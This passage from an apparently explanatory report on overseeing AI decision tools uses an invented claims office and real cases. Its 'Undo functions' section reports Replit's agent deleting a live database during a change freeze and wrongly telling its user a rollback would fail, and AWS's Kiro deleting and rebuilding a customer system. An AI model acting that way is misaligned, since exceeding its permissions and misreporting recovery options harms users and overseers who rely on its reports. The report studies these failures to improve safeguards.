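In his worked example, the tool is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final results are right. Judging the tool by those results would overstate its accuracy by 35%.

The claims office's tool is usually wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, so 0.6% of decisions are wrong after review (ignoring correct recommendations that reviewers change to wrong ones). Suppose an update raises the tool's error rate to 3%, and the reviewers suspect a problem, check more carefully and catch 80% of the errors. The final error rate is still 0.6%. A manager who saw only that figure might decide to give the tool more authority and end the review, which would raise the final error rate to 3%.

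Even if the reviewers kept catching 40% of errors, auditing final decisions would detect the fault less often than auditing recommendations, which detects it 88% of the time. The expected number of errors in 500 final decisions would rise from three to nine, and an alarm set at 11 errors would detect the fault only 29% of the time. Lowering the alarm to eight errors would raise that to 68%, with about as many false alarms as auditing recommendations.

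Azevedo suggests checking a sample of the system's output before anyone corrects it, or scoring answers that the system produces in parallel but that are never used. The claims office can check uncorrected output by storing each recommendation before a reviewer opens the claim. It should also audit the final decision, since that is what the claimant receives. Comparing the stored recommendations with the final decisions also shows whether reviewers are catching a smaller share of the errors.

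The same formula shows when review cannot make up for a bad tool. At a 3% error rate and a 40% catch rate, reviewing every claim still leaves 1.8% wrong. To get back to 1%, reviewers would have to catch two out of every three errors. If they can't, restoring prior review is not enough, and the office has to go back to the old version or take the decisions away from the tool.

Masking gets worse when one system's corrected output feeds the next. In Azevedo's simulated chain of five stages, the ratio of corrected to uncorrected quality rose from 1.77 at the first stage to 2.20 at the last. Azevedo also found that average quality can hide a weakness in a shared source. When a source that fed two branches failed, quality fell by 29% at the point where the branches joined, but average quality barely changed. A claims tool and a machine reviewer that rely on the same document reader would have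 this weakness.

He also estimates how long a system can run before a person must step in by dividing the margin above the lowest acceptable quality by the rate at which quality is falling. If the office tolerates a 1.5% error rate and a tool's rate is 1% and rising by 0.1 percentage points a month, the tool can run for five months. In his simulations, this method overestimated the time by about 20%, so four months would be safer.

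Azevedo, an independent researcher, tested the theory on simulations built from its own assumptions and on a reconstructed software project, not in a working organisation. The reviewers in his model catch a fixed share of errors and never make a correct answer wrong. The case for measuring uncorrected output follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on the simulations, but the simulations can't show how often masking misleads real managers.

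### Finding and repairing the affected cases

Suppose the office installs a faulty update on Monday and the alarm goes off on Friday. The tool has made 10,000 decisions that week. About 300 are wrong, 200 of them because of the fault. The audit has found only about 15 of the wrong decisions, so the office has to find the rest.

A log makes that much easier. For each decision, it should record the version of the tool, the information it used, its recommendation, any change a reviewer made, and what took effect and when. Staff can then pick out everything the new version decided and run it through the old one. If the answers differ on 250 claims, checking those by hand takes five officer-days. If nobody recorded the information or the version, staff may have to recheck all 10,000 claims, which takes 200 officer-days. The comparison won't find errors that both versions make, so the ordinary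 audit has to continue.

The office should reopen the affected cases itself. Under Robodebt, people who didn't appeal got no benefit from the rulings won by those who did. The office should send each affected claimant a notice explaining what went wrong, what it has changed, and how she can recover costs, such as loan interest, without first filing an appeal.

Wrong refusals take priority because rent is due within 14 days. If five officers check the 250 claims on the following Monday and payment takes two days, someone refused on the first day gets her money on day nine. The smaller fault typically runs for 36 working days before anyone notices it. By then, many claimants would be past the 14 days, and paying arrears would not be enough to put things right for them.

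The claims office should also name one person and a deputy for each shift who can stop the tool without asking the supplier or the manager whose targets depend on it. They need written guidance of the kind that Knight Capital lacked. Since nearly half of the alarms will be false, the office shouldn't punish them for stopping a tool that turns out to be sound.

### Undo functions that nobody has tested

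In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a programming agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a freeze on all changes was in force. The freeze evidently did not cut off the agent's access. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, a pause at a fixed step whatever the agent produces, from escalation, a pause that depends on the agent's own assessment. An order not to change anything is as weak as escalation if the agent can still make changes.

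When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent answered that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, apparently Replit's own, a rollback includes database changes.

So a working undo existed, but the user learned this only after he needed it. The opposite mistake would have been worse, because someone who wrongly believes that her backups work finds out only when she needs them and has nothing to fall back on. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer from the agent.

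According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed to the company's one-click restore and promised a review of the incident. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones. That is probably the more valuable change, because an agent that can reach only a development database can't destroy live records.

The second case is more disputed. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's programming agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard.

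Amazon calls the event brief and extremely limited. It says the interruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It blames misconfigured access controls, not AI. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to an Amazon statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had caused at least one other disruption, which Amazon denies.

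Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. But permissions are part of what an organisation delegates, so if the engineer's access was wider than anyone intended, the agent's authority was too. Amazon has since made a colleague's review mandatory for access to live systems, which addresses that problem whether a person or a program makes the change.

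Deleting a system and rebuilding it is a reasonable repair if the rebuild is quick, but this one was not quick if the 13-hour figure is correct. The claims office has to measure its correction time before using it in the reversibility test, so it should regularly restore a backup onto a separate machine, compare the records and time the work. It should also reverse a few test decisions from start to finish, including the payment and the letter. It should not restore the whole database after a bad week, because that would erase about 9,700 correct decisions along with the 300 wrong ones.

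### Whether people can still do the work

An office that withdraws a tool's authority has to give the decisions to someone else, and its staff may have become worse at making them while the tool was in use.

The best-known evidence on whether using AI weakens doctors' own skills comes from four centres in Poland that introduced it to help find growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points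 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A loss of skill or attention would explain this, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors were busier in the second. Even with AI, examinations found adenomas in only 25.3% of cases, less than doctors had previously found alone, which suggests that something besides their unaided skill had changed. The 19 doctors were all very experienced, so the result may not hold for trainees, and the study cannot show whether the loss would last. The result is a good reason for an organisation to measure its own staff's performance, but the figure is too uncertain to use for planning.

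The claims office's fallback plan could fail if its reviewers become even modestly slower. If the tool stops, the office can keep paying renewals at the old rate for a while, which leaves 400 disputed claims a day. The eight reviewers can just manage these at a little over seven minutes each. But if they have grown used to starting from the tool's draft and now need ten minutes without it, they would decide 288 claims a day, and the queue would grow by 112 a day.

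### The Pentagon's attempt to replace Claude

Dependence on a supplier can make withdrawal harder still. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's model Claude because of a dispute over how it could be used, not because of errors. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

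Officials knew that replacing Claude would be difficult. One had already conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Claude was then the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. A memo dated 6 March, published in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's technology. It allowed exemptions only for critical work that had no viable alternative and a plan to reduce the risk.

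Changing the model takes minutes, but retraining the people who have learned to rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes other obstacles. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir had used Claude Code to build parts of its Maven targeting system and would have to rebuild them. Some staff went back to searching large datasets in Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had handled. Others delayed, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement.

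On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the move off Anthropic was about 90% complete and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's right to exclude Anthropic (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 5 October, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using the company's products. The BBC's sources said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

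Most of the people quoted had an interest in how difficult the change appeared. Contractors and enthusiastic users had reasons to stress the difficulty, while Michael, who claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, had reasons to play it down. None of these accounts measures whether the work got worse during the change, but they do show that an organisation with great resources and a direct order needed more than seven months to remove one supplier.

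Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The arms maker Lockheed Martin said that it expected minimal effects and that no part of its work depended on one supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Dependence can also be hidden inside other companies' products. A contracts lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (2026) said that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain.

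A second supplier is a fallback only if its tool has passed the office's tests. The claims office already has 5,000 renewals with known answers, and it could run them through a rival tool every few months. It should keep its test cases, instructions and logs in a form that another company's software can read. It should also ask its supplier which underlying model the tool uses. The contract should require enough notice of withdrawal for the office to finish testing a replacement.

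### Drills in working without the tool

Airlines have faced a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, after finding an increase in manual handling errors.

The claims office can get much of this practice from its audit. The officers who recheck 100 claims a day work without seeing the tool's answer, as they would have to if it stopped. If the two auditors and eight reviewers took turns, each of the ten would spend one day in five deciding claims unaided. The office could record their speed and accuracy and compare them with figures from before the tool was introduced. An officer who was slow or out of practice wouldn't harm claimants, because the audit answer takes effect only if a third person confirms that the tool was wrong.

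The audit doesn't test the rest of the plan, so the office could also switch the tool off for half a day, two or three times a year. Most of the staff would get no warning, because a drill they had prepared for would overstate how well they cope. The office would measure how long the person on duty takes to stop the tool, how long staff take to list every decision made by a given version, and how many urgent claims they can decide by hand. Half a day is short enough for renewals to wait, and staff can turn the tool back on if the queue of first payments grows too long.

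Staff don't need to keep every skill the tool has replaced. If the tool has paid renewals reliably for years and the office can safely extend old awards for several weeks, slow manual renewals may be tolerable. Refusals and first payments can't wait that long, so the office needs enough people who can take over those decisions immediately and make them well. If a drill shows that the office no longer has enough, it should train or hire more before giving the tool any further authority.

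## Why staff turn to unapproved tools, and how to set controls they follow

An office can test, cap and withdraw only the tools it knows about. Suppose a reviewer in the invented claims office has a 60-page medical history to read and a little over seven minutes to decide the claim. She photographs the pages with her phone, uploads them to a public chatbot and bases her decision on its summary. The chatbot is an unapproved tool, meaning an AI tool that staff use for work without their employer's permission or knowledge. Security specialists often call such tools "shadow AI".

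The office's log will show that a person decided the claim. If the chatbot's summary left out a diagnosis, the daily audit may still find the wrong decision, because the second officer reads the whole file. But the office will treat it as the reviewer's own mistake and won't look for other claims she decided the same way. Staff can list and reopen every claim that a faulty version of the approved tool decided, but they can't do this for claims handled through a private account. Nor can the person on duty switch the chatbot off. The office has never tested the chatbot on claims, so nobody knows whether it gets 1% of them wrong or 20%.

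Unapproved use can also distort the office's tests of its own staff. If reviewers ask a chatbot whether a recommendation looks right, the office's measured catch rate partly reflects the chatbot's performance and may change whenever its supplier updates the model. If the auditors use one, their answers are no longer independent. The chatbot may make the same mistakes as the approved tool, and the audit would then count them as correct.

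### The compliance budget

The reviewer probably knows the rule and has decided that it isn't worth following. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefit they expected. They followed rules up to a point, after which their compliance declined. The compliance budget is this limited willingness to put up with rules. It covers all the rules together, so staff may skip a new 20-second step because of the ten steps they already follow.

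Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and they took place long before chatbots. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, supports the main point, since it identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work as a reason for breaking the rules. However, an interviewee who ignored a rule out of carelessness may prefer to blame her workload. Still, the theory fits AI tools well, because a chatbot saves the reviewer time immediately, while a bad summary harms a claimant she may never hear from again.

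Controls that are each sensible could together easily exceed the claims office's time budget. Suppose that for each disputed claim the reviewer must sign in to a separate records system, write down her own answer before she sees the tool's, and type a reason for her decision. If each step takes a minute, she has about four minutes left to read the file.

Beautement and colleagues argue that an organisation should spend its compliance budget where compliance matters most. To do so, the office has to know how much time each control takes and what it prevents. Suppose reviewers spend 30 seconds typing a reason for each of the 2,000 daily claims. This takes 1,000 minutes, more than a third of their day, and prevents one wrong decision. A second check of 100 refusals takes 720 minutes and prevents four, which is 180 minutes per error prevented, compared with 1,000 for the typed reasons. The office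 could ask for a reason on only one claim in ten, chosen at random, and save its reviewers 900 minutes a day.

### How common unapproved use is

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. They found that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work and a third used it at least weekly. Almost half admitted to using it inappropriately. According to TechInformed, the survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and the inappropriate use included breaking company policy by uploading sensitive information to public tools.

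Using AI inappropriately is different from using an unapproved tool. An employee can break the rules with an approved tool, for example by pasting in a file she has no right to see. She can also use an unapproved tool without breaking any rule about AI, because her employer has none. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 40% of respondents said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

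A 2026 survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing digital operations, found a higher figure. According to Lee, a reporter for DigitalToday, 66% of office workers had used AI tools that their companies did not allow, with 72% doing so in companies with at least 1,500 employees and 60% in smaller ones. Vendors of workplace software benefit from concern about uncontrolled technology. The figure also appears to count people who tried a banned tool once the same as those who rely on one every day.

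In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026). Where employers had neither encouraged chatbots nor provided a chatbot or training, 41% of workers had used one for work at least once, but only 7% used one daily. Some of these employers allowed chatbots without promoting them, so not all of this use was against the employer's wishes.

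Only about 6% of the Danish workers faced an explicit ban, so at most about 6% of those surveyed could have broken one, far below PagerDuty's 66%. The two surveys cover different people at different times, but much of the gap probably comes from the meaning of "not allowed", which may include any tool missing from an approved list. To find its own figure, an office could survey its staff anonymously and ask which tools they used in the past week, rather than whether they have ever used a banned one.

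### Do strict controls cause it?

The best evidence that bans lead to evasion comes from Italy, where the data-protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the public records of about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France before and after the ban. Since the ban applied only in Italy, a change that occurred only there was probably due to the ban.

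The paper's best-known result is that output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a programmer with a listed organisation published finished software on a given day, which fell from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%. Broader measures of the same programmers' work did not fall significantly, and programmers without a listed organisation showed no clear effect.

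That paper has since been replaced by a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant fall in overall output. Less experienced programmers (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing beginners down, or it may have distracted them, but the data can't show which.

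The evidence that people evaded the ban has held up better. On the first working day after the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country, rose by 52 points on an index from 0 to 100. The average rise over the week was about 21 points. Tor is a network that hides where its users are. Some of its entry points, called bridges, are not publicly listed, which makes them harder for firewalls to identify. The number of bridge users in Italy rose by about 9%, although use of the ordinary entry points barely changed.

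These figures make it likely that the ban led some people to look for a way around it, but they don't show how many got back to ChatGPT or how many used it for work. The ban also came from a national regulator, which, unlike an employer, can't dismiss someone for breaking a rule. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices, so much of the evasion may have happened on private devices. An employer would find that harder to deal with than open use, because it can't monitor work or recover data on those devices.

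Danish workers used chatbots more when their employers supported it. The share who had ever used one at work was 57% where the employer only provided a chatbot, 69% where it only offered training, and 76% where it only encouraged use. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Humlum and Vestergaard compared similar workers in the same occupation, and found that a firm's size, age and productivity explained very little of whether it encouraged chatbots. But enthusiastic workers may have pushed their employers to offer support, so the pattern doesn't prove that support caused the extra use. The survey also didn't separate approved tools from unapproved ones, so it can't show whether encouragement draws people away from unapproved tools.

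The Danish figures also suggest that strict controls are not the main reason staff turn to unapproved tools. Few workers faced a ban, and among those whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, two in five had used them. Of the employers that encouraged chatbots, 39% did not provide one, so even employees who are encouraged to use them may have to find their own. An employee who then opens a free account has done nothing wrong, but her employer has no log of her use and no way to find the decisions it affected.

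Bans also stop some people from using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), found that many saw the value of ChatGPT but were held back by employers' restrictions or felt they needed training. Only 10% of workers cited fear of being replaced by AI, according to Chicago Booth. A strict rule therefore leads some staff to give up AI and others to hide their use of it. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how large each group is and how much harm the hidden use does.

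### The harm from unapproved use

Most available figures on harm concern data breaches. The latest annual study sponsored by IBM and conducted by the Ponemon Institute (IBM, 2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and puts the average cost at $4.99 million. According to Cybersecurity Dive, unapproved AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than twice the share a year earlier. More than two-thirds of the organisations had no process for limiting unapproved AI.

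All 602 organisations had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether unapproved AI makes one more likely. That would require comparing them with similar organisations that had no breach. Even where unapproved AI was involved in a breach, it may not have caused it. The increase is based on only two years of data, because IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to examine unapproved AI. IBM also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

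Approved AI can leak data too. More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications, and 92% of those whose models were attacked had not controlled access properly. An employer that moves its staff from a public chatbot to a badly secured internal one may gain little.

None of these figures would include a claimant who lost her benefit because a chatbot left out a diagnosis. To estimate that risk, the claims office could take several hundred old claims with known answers, remove anything that identifies the claimant, and run them through the chatbots its staff are most likely to use. It could then compare the chatbots' error rates with the approved tool's.

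### When a control does more harm than good

Suppose that each time someone in the claims office uses the approved tool, there is a 0.1% risk of a serious incident, such as a leak or an uncorrected wrong decision. A new control halves this to 0.05%, but it is tiresome, and some staff move to an unapproved tool with a risk of 0.5%. If *s* is the share of uses that move, the average risk after the change is

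(1 − *s*) × 0.05% + *s* × 0.5%

The control backfires when this average is above the original 0.1%. If *r*₀ is the risk without the control, *r*₁ the risk with it, and *r*ᵤ the risk of the unapproved tool, that happens when

*s* > (*r*₀ − *r*₁) / (*r*ᵤ − *r*₁)

With the office's figures, the threshold is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. In 10,000 uses, the office would expect 10 incidents without the control, and 5 with it if no uses moved to unapproved tools. If 20% of uses moved, it would expect 14.

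The table shows the share of uses that must move to unapproved tools before a control backfires, starting from a risk of 0.1%. That share depends on how well the control works and how dangerous the unapproved tools are.

| Risk per use with the control | Unapproved risk 0.2% | Unapproved risk 0.5% | Unapproved risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (weak control) | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 33% | 11% | 5% |
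| 0.01% (strong control) | 47% | 18% | 9% |

A weak control backfires even if only a few people avoid it, so an office that wants to ease the burden on its staff should start by removing the rules that prevent least. The averages can also mislead, because the uses that staff move to unapproved tools may not be typical. Staff are most tempted to use a chatbot on long, complicated claims, where it is most likely to go wrong. If the uses that moved carried a 1% risk, the control would backfire at 5% avoidance rather than 11%.

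Some staff will go back to working by hand. If 20% of uses stopped altogether and manual work carried none of this risk, the threshold would rise from 11% to about 13%. A complete ban leaves no approved use, so it backfires when the share of uses that continue in secret exceeds *r*₀ / *r*ᵤ, which is 20% here. This calculation leaves out the mistakes people make without the tool and the time they lose.

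The office can't observe *s* directly, but it can get a rough idea from the approved tool's log. Suppose daily uses fall from 1,000 to 850 after the office adds a control. If the demand for AI help hasn't changed, at most 15% of uses have moved to unapproved tools. If staff are getting through fewer claims than before, many of them have probably gone back to working by hand. If they are getting through as many as before, the office should suspect that they have found another tool.

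### Unapproved scribes in the NHS

Doctors in England had a strong reason to break the rules on ambient scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes for them. NHS England (2026), which runs the country's health service, claims the tools could save up to two or three minutes per patient. At that rate, a doctor who saw 25 patients a day would save 50 to 75 minutes. The claim comes from an announcement promoting the technology, so it may be optimistic, but even half that saving would be attractive.

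On 9 June 2025, NHS England's chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned in a letter that AI scribes that did not comply with its standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice" (Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*). He listed risks to clinical safety and data protection. HSJ (2025) reported that liability for using such a product would fall on the local hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician. It also noted that the government was about to speed up the introduction of scribes, so doctors were hearing that scribes would become more common while being warned that they might be personally liable for choosing the wrong one.

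Meeting the requirements for an AI scribe was hard for a small practice. According to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors, any scribe that summarised consultations had to be registered as at least a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk category. The practice had to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data-protection assessment before using it, and a trained clinical safety officer had to oversee it. SSLMCs thought it unrealistic for every practice to appoint such an officer. The practitioner-level course cost £475 and had few places, and many of the regional NHS bodies that were supposed to help could not yet do so consistently. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, also told practices to carry out both assessments, because practices would be responsible for the consequences (Digital Health News' *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools*).

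In terms of the compliance budget, the letter made breaking the rules riskier but did not make following them easier. It may also have discouraged honesty, because a doctor who had already used an unapproved scribe for months had good reason not to mention it once she knew she might be liable.

NHS England made compliance easier on 16 January 2026, just over seven months later, by publishing a registry of 19 suppliers that had certified that they met its standards. According to Patient Safety Learning, more than a hundred such companies were thought to be in the market, and only about a fifth of those supplying the NHS were on the list. Doctors who used an unlisted supplier had to change product, wait for their supplier to join, or keep using it against the rules. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* later listed 30 suppliers.

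The registry mostly saves practices the work of finding a supplier and collecting its documents. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains that NHS England only makes preliminary checks that suppliers' evidence is complete and does not endorse any supplier. Each local body still has to do its own assessments. A local body may run a pilot for up to four months, but not to avoid the standards.

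The rules became lighter again on 29 July 2026. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, decided that some scribes that only transcribe and summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Scribes intended to support diagnosis or treatment still count as medical devices. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) also tells boards to train staff, consider the risk of automation bias and check whether an update has changed what a product does.

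This change adds some risk, because a summary can omit the symptom that matters, just as the Home Office's software can omit a fact from an asylum interview. But a small increase in the risk of approved products may be worthwhile if it brings people back from much riskier ones. In the invented claims office, suppose a fifth of all uses are on unapproved tools with a 0.5% risk. Letting the approved tool's risk rise from 0.05% to 0.06% would lower the overall risk if about two in every hundred uses moved back to it.

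It is unclear whether doctors have moved back. The quoted parts of the June letter describe unapproved scribes as widely used but give no number, so there is no baseline. NHS England could find out with two anonymous surveys a year apart.

### Comparing the remedies

An employer has several ways to reduce unapproved use, and the evidence for most of them is thin.

| Remedy | How it should help | Evidence |
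|---|---|---|
| An approved tool of equal quality | Staff gain little by going elsewhere | Danish workers use AI more where employers provide it, but unapproved use was not measured |
| Fast approval | Staff wait less for a tool they may use | The NHS case suggests that slow approval is a problem |
| Rules by type of data | Staff can tell at once what is allowed | Mostly reasoning; some employers already do this |
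| Amnesty for disclosure | The employer can find and repair affected decisions | Reasoning only |
| Blocking | The unapproved tool is harder to reach | Restrictions deter some Danish workers; Italy's ban increased evasion |

Providing a good tool is the most promising remedy, because it removes the reason for breaking the rule. Samsung and JPMorgan both moved from restrictions to tools under their own control. The tool has to be about as good as what staff can get for free, and an office can check this by having a few staff try both on the same anonymised files. If the office keeps the same version so that its test results remain valid, public chatbots may be much better within a year. It should therefore test a new version regularly, perhaps every three months, and tell staff when to expect it.

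A popular approved tool can increase total harm even if each use is safer. In Denmark, daily chatbot use was four times as common where employers encouraged it, provided a chatbot and trained staff as where they did nothing. If use in an office quadrupled, the risk per use would have to fall by three-quarters to keep the number of incidents the same. In the claims office, moving from an unapproved tool with a 0.5% risk per use to an approved one with a 0.1% risk would then reduce incidents by only 20%.

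Fast approval needs deadlines that depend on what the tool will do. The claims office could promise an answer within two days for a tool that improves the wording of general leaflets, since it involves no personal data and a person reads the result. A tool that summarises medical evidence needs a proper test, which may take months. Staff will find the wait easier to accept if they know when the decision will come and have something they can use in the meantime. A quick refusal with a reason is better than silence, which staff may take as permission.

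Rules based on the type of data are easy to follow because an employee can apply them quickly. The claims office could allow any tool for published information, and only approved tools for anything about a claimant. Danish employers seem to set rules partly by type of data, since the remaining bans are in jobs that handle sensitive data, such as financial advice, or that demand factual accuracy, such as law. But a rule about data doesn't limit a tool's influence over decisions. A reviewer could remove the claimant's name, ask a public chatbot whether to refuse the claim, and follow its advice without breaking the rule. The office also needs a rule that no decision about a claim may rely on a tool that isn't connected to the office's log.

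An amnesty would help the office correct past decisions. The office could give staff a month to report any unapproved tools they had used on claims, and promise not to punish them for it. Staff would also hand over their chat histories, which may be the only record of which claims were affected, and the office could then recheck those claims, starting with the refusals. The promise should not cover use that continues after the month ends. Some staff won't trust it, particularly if their employer has disciplined people for honest mistakes before. If an anonymous survey finds far more unapproved use than staff reported under the amnesty, the office will know that staff distrust is a problem too.

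Blocking public chatbots on office computers prevents people from pasting in whole files without thinking, and it tells those who didn't know the rule. It won't stop someone from using a chatbot on their phone. The office should introduce the approved tool before blocking the others, because people who lose a tool they rely on and have no replacement have the most reason to get around the block. The blocked page could redirect them to the approved tool.

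A strict ban is still right where a mistake would be serious and permanent and the employer can enforce the rule. An agency that holds the new addresses of people who have fled violent partners can't take back a leaked address. If staff read those records only on computers with no internet connection, in a room where phones are forbidden, very little chatbot use will continue in secret, well below the ban's break-even point. The seriousness of the harm doesn't make a ban work without such measures. If the agency bans chatbots but leaves the addresses on ordinary laptops, it may only push staff to use chatbots on their own phones, and it would protect people better by restricting access to the records.

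Employers also have good reason to ban an untested tool while they examine it. The ban should have a date for the decision, because staff will accept a temporary rule more readily than an open-ended one. It should also be narrow. A rule against using unlogged tools to decide claims takes up far less of the compliance budget than a rule against all AI, and it covers the uses that could lead to someone losing her home.
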